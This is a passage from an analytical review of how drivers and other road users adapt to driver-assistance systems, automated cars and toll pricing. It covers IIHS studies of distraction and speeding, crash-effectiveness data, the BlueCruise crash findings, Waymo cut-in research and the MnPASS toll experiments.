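The correction also gives a figure of 17 times for taking both hands off the wheel, again compared with the start of the study, but that comparison looks wrong. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same ten drivers, and its figure of 17 compares Pilot Assist with unassisted driving in the last two weeks. The odds of having both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist were a little under ten times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two. Drivers had both hands off for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first half of the month and 6.2% in the second.

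The 2024 paper added 19 drivers, all from the Boston area. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the three years of data collection, without the researchers asking, so the team split the drivers into three groups. Group A, the ten drivers from the 2021 paper, drove before either update, group B between the updates, and group C after both. Analysts watched the video for tasks that occupy the eyes and hands, such as using a phone or the car's screen, eating and grooming, and counted only highway driving above 25 miles per hour. The table shows the share of driving time that drivers spent on these tasks.

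| Group | Unassisted, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Unassisted, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist (first half, second half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6, 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4, 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0, 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than with it off, but in the last two weeks they were more distracted with it on. IIHS summarized the study as finding that all three groups were more distracted with the system than without it, which is true of these two groups only in the last two weeks. Reagan and colleagues think that drivers came to trust the system and moved their attention elsewhere.

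The last column is a reason for caution. Group A's figure for the last two weeks comes from one hour of driving with Pilot Assist, split among ten people, and group B's comes from about 36 minutes. The rise in group B is almost entirely in eating, grooming and similar tasks, which took up roughly nine of those minutes, so a couple of drivers could account for it. The rise in group A's overall distraction was not statistically significant, since the confidence interval just included no change.

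Group C supplied far more data, and its behaviour with Pilot Assist hardly changed over the month. These drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start, roughly twice as much as when they drove the same cars unassisted. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some people adapt to partial automation almost at once. If group C did most of its adapting in the first few days, a comparison of the two halves of the month would not show it.

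The groups also differed in too many ways to tell why group C behaved as it did. The researchers had recruited its members because they drove at least 100 highway miles a week. The first software update had made the steering cut out less often, and the second had made the warnings more noticeable. In training, groups A and B heard mostly about the system's limits, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. Drivers in all three groups also chose when to switch on Pilot Assist, so they may have used it mainly on quiet stretches where they would have eaten or picked up a phone anyway.

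Getting used to a borrowed car could also explain part of the change. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) followed 30 people in five models of car for six to eight weeks, with control conditions. The drivers multitasked more as the weeks passed, but the increase did not depend on whether the automation was in use. Strayer and colleagues concluded that people may simply have become comfortable multitasking in those particular cars. Other results from the study do point to the automation. System warnings became more frequent over time. In a test of how quickly drivers noticed a signal, those new to partial automation seemed to pay more attention with it on than off, but after six weeks or more of practice that attention had declined, at least on easy roads. In the Volvo data, group B became less distracted when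 driving unassisted and more distracted when driving assisted. Familiarity with the car would not explain this difference, but the finding again depends on those 36 minutes.

### Tesla drivers and the timing of warnings

In the Tesla study, Mueller and colleagues looked for a more strategic response, in which drivers learn the warning sequence and plan around it. In surveys, regular users of partial automation had said that they found the early reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked lockouts. The researchers therefore expected drivers to come to accept the early warning and avoid the later stages. Drivers would then stop paying attention more often but for shorter periods, which would trigger more first reminders and fewer escalations.

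Researchers analysed a month of driving by 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. Each driver had received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. With Autopilot on, they drove 12,161 miles and triggered 3,858 warnings, 98% of which did not escalate beyond the first reminder.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders that went no further, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
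| Warnings that escalated, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Warnings that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Over a month, first reminders rose by 26% and escalations fell by 64%, as the researchers had expected. Video showed that in the ten seconds before and after a first reminder, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. They also spent 9 points more of that time looking away from both the road and the car's display, and 9 points more on tasks unrelated to driving. Once a warning ended, they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than they had in the first week. A carmaker that judged its monitor by the number of escalated warnings, a natural choice because those are the serious ones, could mistake the fall in escalations for better compliance.

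The 26% rise in first reminders understates the change. In week one, most reminders went to people who were touching the wheel, and many of them presumably learned to hold it so that the sensor could detect their hands. Combining the first and last rows of the table gives roughly 50 reminders per 1,000 miles to drivers with no hands on the wheel in week one, and roughly 190 in week four. These are estimates, because the hands were not visible in the video for nearly a fifth of the warnings, but they suggest that such reminders more than tripled. Tesla could not have found this in its own warning logs, because a torque sensor cannot distinguish a resting hand from an absent one. As with the shop's accurate predictions at its stable price, the system's own numbers improved despite a problem that only an outside measurement could reveal.

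Mueller and colleagues are hopeful that if people learn a system's limits this quickly, designers can use those limits to teach them better habits. Mueller calls the escalating reminders "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", and the lockout data support her, since one driver accounted for 12 of the study's 16 lockouts and reacted faster to the warnings as the month went on. The researchers suggest starting the warnings earlier, escalating them faster and perhaps adjusting the sequence to each driver's record.

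It is hard to say whether the drivers were safer in week four. Earlier research had found that the longer a driver looks away, the more likely a crash becomes, so many short lapses may be better than a few long ones. IIHS adds that lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. The study recorded no crash outcomes, and the researchers examined behaviour only around the warnings, so drivers' attention over the rest of the trip is unknown. They also could not separate learning about Autopilot from learning about the car, or tell whether behaviour had settled by week four. Nor did they establish what drivers believed about the system, and a driver can adjust to the reminders without working out their timing.

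According to the abstract, people also learned to respond more quickly, which is only partly right. First reminders were about 0.4 seconds shorter after the first week. But drivers with both hands off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on it in both week one and week four.

Other parts of a system's design also seem to shape drivers' habits. Some partial automation systems switch off as soon as the driver tries to steer, while others let the driver steer along with them. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a study in which drivers accustomed to the first kind were less willing to steer, or even to put their hands on the wheel, in a tricky situation.

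### Faster driving and risk compensation

Safety researchers have long worried about risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks and so lose some of the protection. In driver assistance, the most measurable form is speed. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) describes four weeks of driving by 40 people in the Boston area, in the same two models as the original Volvo and Range Rover trial. The drivers were 24% more likely to exceed the limit on highways with adaptive cruise control or Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. Telematics Wire's *IIHS study finds drivers significantly more likely to speed* gives the underlying figures as 95% with the systems on and 77% without.

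How far drivers exceeded the limit changed less. Where the limit was 55 miles per hour, people who were speeding went a little more than 1 mile per hour faster with the systems on. IIHS used a common formula for crash outcomes to estimate that this made the risk of a fatal crash about 10% higher. The estimate doesn't come from observed crashes, and the formula leaves out ways adaptive cruise control may make driving safer, such as longer following distances and gentler, earlier braking.

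A later MIT study, *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior* (Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman, 2025), found much the same with different cars. It compared Tesla Model 3s using Autopilot with Cadillac CT6s using Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system. The 24 drivers covered about 38,000 miles. With the automation on, they stayed over the speed limit for significantly longer and exceeded it by slightly more than when driving manually. The Autopian's *Having Driver Assistance Tech In Your Car Probably Causes You To Speed* quotes the paper's caution that the increase "may or may not be a result of the presence of the automation software".

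That caution applies to the IIHS result too. Drivers tend to switch on cruise control when the road is clear, which is also when they can speed. The controls may also contribute, because both models in the IIHS study let the driver raise the set speed by 5 miles per hour with one button press, and someone who wants to go 2 over the limit may settle for 5. Neither explanation requires the driver to feel safer. The distraction results are similarly ambiguous, because boredom alone could lead a driver to pick up a phone. Some evidence even suggests the opposite, since Strayer's drivers used automation less when the driving was demanding.

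There is fairly good evidence that people drive differently with these systems on, but only weak evidence that they do so because they feel protected. For safety, the reason may matter less than the net effect. A car that keeps its lane and its distance gives some protection to a driver who looks away. Reagan and colleagues write that the result depends on whether this protection outweighs the extra looking away that it encourages, and judging that requires evidence about crashes.

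### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

Features that intervene only in an emergency clearly help. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with the US road-safety regulator, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimates that automatic emergency braking prevents 49% of crashes in which a car hits the one in front. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports on more than 700,000 crashes of recent General Motors cars. Injury crashes were 57% less common with automatic emergency braking and 14% less common with lane keeping assistance, which steers briefly when a car starts to drift out of its lane.

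Lane centering, which steers continuously, adds little detectable safety benefit to lane keeping assistance. In the PARTS data, cars with lane keeping assistance had 5.3% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road, and cars that also had lane centering had 4.4% fewer. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9.2% and 10.6%. Lane centering is only half of partial automation, but it is what distinguishes partial automation from adaptive cruise control.

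Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, made the most careful attempt to isolate the effect of partial automation as a whole. Insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars had already shown no extra benefit from it, but the claims included many low-speed bumps on streets where few drivers would switch it on. Cicchino used police reports from 17 states and examined only highway crashes in which a car ran into the one ahead or drifted out of its lane, the two kinds that partial automation might prevent.

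According to IIHS (2024), Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking ran into the car ahead 49% less often than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. The reduction was 54% for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control and 62% for those with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation. Cicchino found the same apparent benefit on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would rarely use ProPILOT, so something else about those cars or their owners must have been responsible for at least part of it. Headlights are a good candidate, because Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones and the differences in crash rates were largest in the dark. For the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes on either kind of road.

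Cicchino also cites a study of Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in crash risk on highways, and an analysis that adjusted Tesla's comparison of crash rates with and without Autopilot. A larger share of Autopilot driving is on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and accounting for this narrowed the gap between the two rates. She concluded that there is "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes.

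There is also no convincing evidence here that the system causes more crashes. These comparisons all come from cars in ordinary use, so they include whatever adaptation the owners had made, which a track test would leave out. But researchers know only whether a car had the system, not whether it was on. If drivers use it for a small part of their mileage, even a large effect in either direction would be hard to see in the totals. PARTS's more recent *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) has the same gap. It found that cars with lane assistance were over-represented in road-departure crashes when the driver was 65 or older, but it did not measure effectiveness and cannot show whether those drivers were relying on the system. The cars in Cicchino's study were also between five and eleven years old, and newer systems may do better.

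### Cameras and hands-free driving

The Volvo and Tesla studies tested monitors that checked for hands on the wheel. Newer systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, so their monitors need a camera to judge where the driver is looking. GM (2026) announced in April that its customers had driven a billion hands-free miles with Super Cruise, and that nearly 750,000 vehicles in North America had the system.

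A camera measures something closer to attention than torque does, but it can detect that a driver is facing forward without showing that the driver has noticed a stopped car. Designers also have to decide how long a glance away to allow, since drivers need to check mirrors and instruments, and drivers can learn any fixed allowance. None of the month-long IIHS studies tested a camera-based monitor, so they don't show whether drivers would learn its timing as quickly as the Tesla drivers learned the timing of their system.

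In each of two fatal crashes in early 2024, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles on a highway. Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that in San Antonio, the driver was looking at the car's display just before hitting another car at 74 miles per hour and killing its driver. In Philadelphia a month later, a drunk driver was looking at a phone, and the crash killed two people. According to CNN (2026), neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away, and the driver monitor had missed glances away from the road.

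The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated both crashes, published its findings on 31 March 2026. It blamed the Philadelphia driver's failure to respond on alcohol and probable phone use, and found that the driver had relied too much on the automation. Collision Repair Mag quotes the NTSB's finding that Ford's monitor "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement". Drivers could also turn off automatic emergency braking and set a cruising speed up to 20 miles per hour above the limit. Ford replied that investigators had found no quality defect or equipment failure in BlueCruise. That is consistent with the NTSB's finding about the monitor, because a monitor can work as designed and still tolerate too much distraction.

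The two crashes show that a monitor's tolerance can matter in a real emergency, which the month-long studies could not show. But two crashes, one involving a drunk driver, cannot show how ordinary users adapt, and the published findings did not establish that either driver had learned how long the monitor would let them look away.

The European New Car Assessment Programme began rating driver assistance in 2020. IIHS reported at the time that the ratings cover how a system monitors the driver and what it does when attention falters, as well as how well it steers and controls speed. IIHS issued its own ratings in March 2024. Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024) reports that 11 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, were rated "poor". Super Cruise was rated only "marginal" despite its camera monitoring, as was one Nissan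 system.

Ratings put pressure on carmakers but don't bind them. The NTSB called for stronger federal guidelines and performance standards for partial automation, monitors that detect distraction better, and changes to BlueCruise to reduce excessive speeding. It also wants cars to record crash data, and in its letter to the US transport secretary, it listed the lack of any federal requirement to do so among the safety problems it had identified (NTSB, 2026). A record of whether the automation was on would fill a gap in every large crash comparison described above.

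## Road users who take advantage of cautious automated cars

People outside an automated car, like those inside it, can adapt to it. If the car reliably gives way, a pedestrian can save time by stepping out in front of it, and a driver can save time by squeezing in ahead of it. Researchers have studied this mostly with fully automated cars, which drive without anyone having to watch the road, especially those of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

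### A pedestrian and a car that always yields

Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) models an encounter between a pedestrian at the kerb and an approaching car as a game of chicken. The pedestrian can cross or wait, and the car can yield or keep going. Each does better if the other gives way, but for the pedestrian a collision is far worse than any delay. With a human at the wheel, the pedestrian should cross only if the driver will yield, and can't be sure of that. If the car always yields, the pedestrian should always cross. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) read this result as a prediction that exploitation will be widespread once such cars are common.

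No real car yields with complete certainty, so the argument depends on how small the chance of failure is. As an illustration, suppose that crossing now is worth 1 to the pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and being hit costs 1,000. If the car fails to yield with probability p, the expected value of crossing is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001p

If the car has a 1% chance of failing to yield, crossing is worth about −9, and the pedestrian should wait. If the chance is 0.01%, crossing is worth about +0.9, and the pedestrian should go. The best choice changes at about one failure in a thousand, so it can differ between two cars that both yield nearly every time.

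Pedestrians would find it hard to learn from experience how often automated cars fail to yield. If the cars failed 1% of the time, a pedestrian would still have better than a one-in-three chance of seeing 100 in a row give way. To be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, the pedestrian would need about 3,000 crossings without a failure. Hardly anyone will collect that evidence in person. People who step out in front of automated cars are probably relying instead on the cars' reputation, on having seen them stop for others, or on a general belief about computers. They are acting strategically, but on a belief that could easily be wrong.

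The game leaves out much of what happens at real crossings. Pedestrians don't have to decide before seeing how the car responds, since they can put a foot in the road, watch whether it slows and step back if it doesn't. Many also have the right of way, so a car that yields to them is only obeying the law. But the game does show a real difficulty for the car's maker. Human drivers can deter pedestrians by looking as if they might not stop. A company can't get the same effect by programming its cars to keep going one time in a hundred, because the cars would hit people. A player in a game of chicken has the advantage if the other player can see that they are unable to swerve, but the maker of an automated car has publicly promised that its car will give way.

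### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars

Alhuraish and colleagues looked for similar behaviour among drivers changing lanes. They searched Waymo's open motion dataset, a public collection of short recordings from its cars, and kept 25,906 clips of 9.1 seconds each from highways and main roads. A program picked out every time a driver cut in front of the Waymo car or a human-driven car within 75 metres of it. They measured the gap from the rear bumper of the car cutting in to the front bumper of the car behind, as the first car crossed into the lane.

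| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers left a median of 2 metres less when cutting in front of the Waymo car. The gap was below 10 metres in 68.0% of those cut-ins, against 51.8% of the others. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size. The two groups overlap heavily, though. In a random pair with one cut-in from each group, the one in front of the Waymo car would have the smaller gap about 57% of the time.

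However, the closest cut-ins, with gaps under 5 metres, were less common in front of the Waymo car. One would expect more of them if drivers were exploiting its caution as far as they could. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the car's reliable braking prevents such small gaps from lasting.

The paper's accounts of the cars' speeds are contradictory. According to its main results, the car cutting in was typically faster than the car behind, by a median of 6.9 km/h in front of the Waymo car and 3.8 km/h in front of human drivers. According to a later passage, the Waymo car was going at least as fast as the other car in 91.4% of cases. The main results are more plausible, because the researchers could calculate a time to collision for only 61 of the 706 cut-ins. That figure exists only when the car behind is catching up, so in the other nine-tenths of cut-ins the gap was steady or growing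 as the car came in.

Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the larger speed difference as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo car to make room for them. But a driver who pulls in at a higher speed is moving away from the car behind, and can safely use a shorter gap. The one cut-in they replay in detail, as a representative case, is of the rarer kind, in which the Waymo car is the faster of the two. It was gaining on the other car by 3 metres per second when that car pulled in, and at the worst moment was 1.1 seconds from hitting it.

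A few of the measurements also need checking. The paper gives medians of 12.1 and 13.2 metres for the smallest distance between the cars during the lane change. These are larger than the median gaps at entry, which is impossible if both are bumper-to-bumper distances, as the paper defines them. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, which is very quick for a car and barely above the 0.5-second minimum that the program accepts. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) found sudden jumps in the speeds in the Waymo recordings they used for *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, and had to smooth them out. Such errors wouldn't necessarily produce a difference between the two groups, but they could if the sensors tracked nearby cars better than distant ones.

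### Other reasons for a shorter gap

Even if every measurement is right, the study only compares two kinds of target at one time. Each clip lasts a few seconds, and nothing connects a driver in one clip with the same driver a month later. The result would be the same whether the gap had shrunk steadily as drivers learned, which would be adaptation, or had been 2 metres shorter since the first day Waymo drove in a city.

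The Waymo car's own driving could also explain the difference. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that it keeps a longer following distance, which may create the space for these cut-ins. In the table, cut-ins in front of the Waymo car are rarer at the shortest and longest gaps and concentrated between 5 and 10 metres. Some human drivers follow closely and others leave much more room, so the gaps that remain after a cut-in also vary. A car that always follows at a similar distance could produce a narrower range of gaps even if nobody noticed that it was automated.

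The two groups of cut-ins also happened in somewhat different traffic. Those in front of the Waymo car were mostly at highway speeds, while the others covered a wider range of city driving. When the researchers compared only cut-ins where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the difference remained, at 7.51 metres against 9.25. The speed of the car behind therefore can't explain the whole difference, but the comparison doesn't account for traffic density, how much room the driver had to begin with or how fast the car cutting in was going.

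The counts also don't show whether drivers choose to cut in front of automated cars more often than human-driven ones. Human-driven cars received 4.5 times as many cut-ins, but each clip contains one Waymo car and any number of human-driven cars. If more than four or five human-driven cars were typically in range, the Waymo car received more cut-ins than the average human-driven car.

### Following distance and trust in the technology

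Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide who meets which car. Rahmati and colleagues (2019) had people drive behind Texas A&M University's automated Chevrolet Bolt. Participants followed it more closely than they followed a human driver and, according to the researchers, also felt more comfortable. Soni and colleagues (2022) ran a "Wizard of Oz" experiment in the Netherlands, in which a person secretly drove a car that participants took to be automated. Participants followed this car more closely too and accepted smaller gaps in front of it, which the researchers attributed to people exploiting its defensive driving.

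In the Dutch study, a hidden human drove the car, so the change in participants' behaviour must have come from the car's appearance, what they had heard about such cars, or how the driver drove.

Another team, whose work Rahmani and colleagues review, divided its participants into believers in automated vehicles and sceptics, and found that only the believers followed the automated car more closely. The team concluded that people's responses depend on how much they trust the technology rather than on how the car in front behaves. A further study found that only aggressive and moderate drivers became more aggressive around automated cars, and that aggressive drivers were the most inclined to exploit them.

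If trust is what matters, the distribution map is incomplete, because the data would depend on more than the model. An advertising campaign or a widely reported crash could change how many people trust automated cars, and that would change how closely people follow a car whose software had stayed the same. The average result of an experiment also depends on how many of its participants trust the cars. A company that tested its cars in a city where few people trust them would learn little about a city where most people do.

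Several analyses of recorded traffic found, as the experiments did, that people follow automated cars more closely. The two reviews differ on whether people also drive more steadily behind them. Rahmani and colleagues report that they do, while Alhuraish and colleagues report more volatile driving. At least one group of researchers doubts all the findings from recorded traffic, because the recordings come from the automated cars' own sensors, which give only a partial view of other road users, and because drivers differ in ways the data don't capture.

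Following closely is also weak evidence of exploitation, because a driver behind an automated car gains nothing from its willingness to yield. A more natural explanation is that the driver expects it to brake less suddenly. That expectation may be wrong, since Rahmani and colleagues found that automated cars keep larger safety margins at junctions without traffic lights, but their caution can create situations human drivers don't expect.

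### Exploitation or a correct estimate of risk

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps they found. Drivers may deliberately take gaps they would not take in front of a human driver, knowing that the automated car won't accelerate to shut them out. Or they may sense, without thinking about automation, that the car behind brakes smoothly, so a smaller gap is safe enough.

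In the crossing game, a pedestrian who correctly puts the chance of failure at 0.01% and walks out has both estimated the risk well and taken advantage of the car. A more useful distinction is whether the manoeuvre works only because the other party does something to its own disadvantage. A pedestrian who forces a car to stop delays its passengers, whereas a driver who slips into a gap that the car was leaving anyway may barely affect them. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the Waymo cars slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h and the human-driven cars by 1.4 km/h. The typical cut-in therefore slowed the Waymo car very little, which is more consistent with a reasonable estimate of risk than with bullying, although a median can hide a minority of much ruder cut-ins.

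An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying a car's appearance and its driving style independently. If people cut in closer to cars with conspicuous roof sensors, however those cars drive, they are acting on a belief about automation. If they cut in closer to cars that drive smoothly, with or without sensors, they need not know anything about automation. The results would matter for safety because people apply a belief about automation even to cars it doesn't fit. Rahmani and colleagues found notable differences between Waymo's cars and those of the ride-hailing company Lyft, though both had visible sensors. A driver who had learned how closely they could cut in front of one company's cars could misjudge the other's.

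Human drivers do not always respond to automated cars by driving more aggressively. At the junctions that Rahmani and colleagues studied, they behaved more consistently towards automated cars than towards one another.

### A simulator with one lane

Replayed traffic cannot react to a cautious car, so nobody in it takes the extra room the car leaves. Simulated drivers can, but Alhuraish and colleagues point out that widely used traffic simulators base their rules for accepting a gap on studies of human drivers among other human drivers. They propose using their own figures instead. This would help only with cars that drive as Waymo's did when the recordings were made.

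A large test on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022 shows how the problem arises. The test aimed to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form in dense traffic when each driver brakes harder than the one ahead. A car that hangs back can absorb a wave by letting the gap in front of it shrink instead of braking. But the gap also encourages other drivers to change lanes into it, and each car that does so makes it smaller.

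*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which used 100 cars that controlled their own speed while a person steered. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controller that ran on the Nissans in the fleet. The researchers trained it in a single-lane simulator. The lead car repeated a drive they had recorded on the highway. The controlled car followed it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. Each simulated driver used a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its distance to the car ahead and how fast that distance is closing.

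Nobody can cut in on a single-lane road, so the only penalty the controller faced for leaving a large gap was the one the engineers set. As a result, one early version opened very large gaps to save fuel, and a later one stayed at the greatest distance the rules allowed until the team added a penalty for distance.

The researchers knew that lane changes were missing, so they added a model of them to check how well the finished controllers coped. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024), which covers a closely related controller, describes this model. At each moment, the model gives a probability that someone cuts in, based on the size of the gap and the speed of the car ahead. Simulated drivers can therefore respond to a larger gap. But the formula is the same for every car, so they treat an automated car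 as they would a person who left the same gap, and their behavior doesn't change with experience. The model also adjusts each cut-in to make it safe, which excludes the unsafe cut-ins that an engineer would most want to know about.

Even these well-behaved lane changes reduced the average gain in fuel economy. Lichtlé and colleagues tested the controller on six recorded drives, with 4% of the cars automated. Fuel economy improved by an average of 11.1% without lane changes and 9.2% with them. Lane changes cut the gain from 17.1% to 8.4% on one drive with heavy stop-and-go traffic, but raised it on two of the calmer drives. More cars also got through when drivers could fill the gaps.

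The team built a different controller for the fleet's Toyotas, with a special mode for recovering after another car cut in. Lee and colleagues justify this mode by noting that the car can't control when others change lanes. This is true of any single cut-in, but the number of cut-ins depends partly on how much room the controller leaves.

Along 4.2 miles of the road, 276 cameras tracked the traffic. The only day without automated cars was Tuesday, when the weather was bad, so Jang and colleagues could not tell what the other mornings would have been like without them. They instead compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest automated car. Those close behind had steadier speeds and, by the team's estimate, used less fuel than those further back. For slower traffic on the Friday, a measure of the spread in speeds and accelerations was 10.2 within 300 metres of an automated car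 and 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres. Jang and colleagues call these findings preliminary. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report that, in the same test, a single automated car in one of the four lanes reduced the swings in speed around it.

Lane changes probably did not cancel out the smoothing, but steadier speeds and lower fuel use cannot show how many drivers moved into the gaps, or whether they did so more often as the week went on. Counting cut-ins in front of automated and ordinary cars would show this. The cameras covered every lane, but the tracking broke vehicles' paths into pieces averaging 18 seconds, which would make counting harder.

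The test could not have revealed much deliberate exploitation. The cars were ordinary models with extra electronics, so other drivers had little chance of recognising them, and the learned controller ran on most of the Nissans for only three mornings. Commuters could respond to a gap, but they had almost no opportunity to learn which cars left gaps.

### When the car becomes more assertive

When people delay automated cars by pushing in front of them, the company can make the cars less accommodating. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo had done this. Waymo told the newspaper that it had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that it needed to do so to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic.

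An automated car can drive more assertively and still brake for anyone in danger, so the chance of being hit need not rise. But a car that slows later or closes a gap sooner looks more like one driven by a human who might not stop, which makes pedestrians less certain that it will. This should discourage people who are unsure whether the car will stop, but it will do less to discourage someone who has worked out that it always does.

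The weeks just after automated cars are made less cautious deserve particular attention. People who have learned that the cars leave plenty of room will keep expecting it until they learn otherwise, and they may step out or pull in when the car no longer allows for it. Recordings from the cautious period would be a poor test of the new driving style, since they would be full of people who expected the car to give way.

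No published study seems to have compared how other road users treated Waymo's cars before and after the change. The cut-in study can't be used for this comparison because its dataset dates from 2021. Researchers could start by applying its method to newer recordings from the same streets, which would let them track behaviour over time, as the original study could not. Waymo's crash record is a poor substitute because it omits cut-ins that end in gentle braking.

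Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether regulators should let automated cars vary their behaviour slightly, within safe limits, to make them harder to exploit. For example, a car could vary how early it starts to slow for someone at the kerb. This would make the car less predictable for careful road users as well as pushy ones.

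## Drivers who read tolls, speed signs and route advice as information

Drivers can read the number on a toll sign, a speed sign or a navigation app as information about road conditions, as well as a price or an instruction. If that information affects their choice of lane more than the price does, raising a toll to keep cars out of a lane will bring more cars in.

### Unannounced price changes in Minnesota

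Minnesota's MnPASS lanes run beside free lanes on Interstates 394 and 35W into Minneapolis. Buses, motorcycles and carpools pay no toll, and people driving alone pay between $0.25 and $8. Engineers wrote the pricing rule by hand. Every three minutes, the system looks up the toll in a table, based on the number of cars per mile in the densest stretch of the toll lane ahead of the driver's entrance. When researchers studied the lanes, the standard toll was $0.25 for up to 11 cars per mile, $1.50 for 19 to 31 and $8 for 50. Traffic in the free lanes did not affect the toll. The engineers assumed that a higher toll would discourage drivers, and the rule's simplicity makes it easier to check whether they were right.

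In *HOT or Not*, Janson and Levinson report on three unannounced changes to the toll table between October 2012 and January 2013. The five-week winter change on I-394 made each toll apply at a lower density, so that the $8 toll began at 40 cars per mile instead of 50. Janson and Levinson compared each trial with the same weeks a year earlier. They then subtracted the year-on-year change over a control period shortly before the trial, when the table was the same in both years.

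| | I-394, October 2012 | I-35W, November 2012 | I-394, winter 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average toll, change on a year earlier | +19% | +11% | +39% |
| The same for the control period | +16% | +69% | −3% |
| Cars per mile, change on a year earlier | +11% | +24% | +8% |
| The same for the control period | +10% | +37% | −6% |
| Elasticity after subtracting the control | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The elasticity is the percentage change in use for each 1% rise in the toll. It is positive in all three columns, so use and tolls moved in the same direction, and below 1, so use changed by a smaller percentage than the toll. Some other ways of calculating it from the first two trials gave negative or wildly varying results. Janson and Levinson also examined two years of ordinary records, comparing each change in the toll with the change in use over the next three minutes. The statistically significant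 elasticities from those records ranged from 0.34 to 0.84.

They suggest that drivers take a high toll as a sign of congestion ahead. The lanes did not display travel times, and drivers approaching the entrance had to decide quickly. The economist Jodi Beggs gave a similar explanation for a toll road in Miami in 2010. She thought drivers treated a $5 trip and a $2 trip as different products because they expected the $5 trip to save more time. If the time saved stayed the same, a higher toll would still deter them.

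Reading the toll as information produces a positive elasticity only if the extra time drivers expect to save is worth more than the extra charge. A driver who values time at $20 an hour would have to conclude from a $1 rise that the lane will save another three minutes. On average, the lanes saved only 0.8 to 2.9 minutes, depending on the highway and the time of day. Drivers paid $61 to $124 for each hour saved, while the state's planners valued an hour at $15.60. Janson and Levinson think drivers probably overestimated the saving, but were also paying for a more predictable trip.

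Carpools are a useful test because they pay no toll and can respond only to the information. In the winter trial, the number of carpools in the toll lane fell by 6.8% from the year before, compared with a fall of 9.4% in the control period. Janson and Levinson count the difference as an increase of 2.6% and suggest that carpools, too, read the toll as a warning, but a smaller fall is weak evidence for that.

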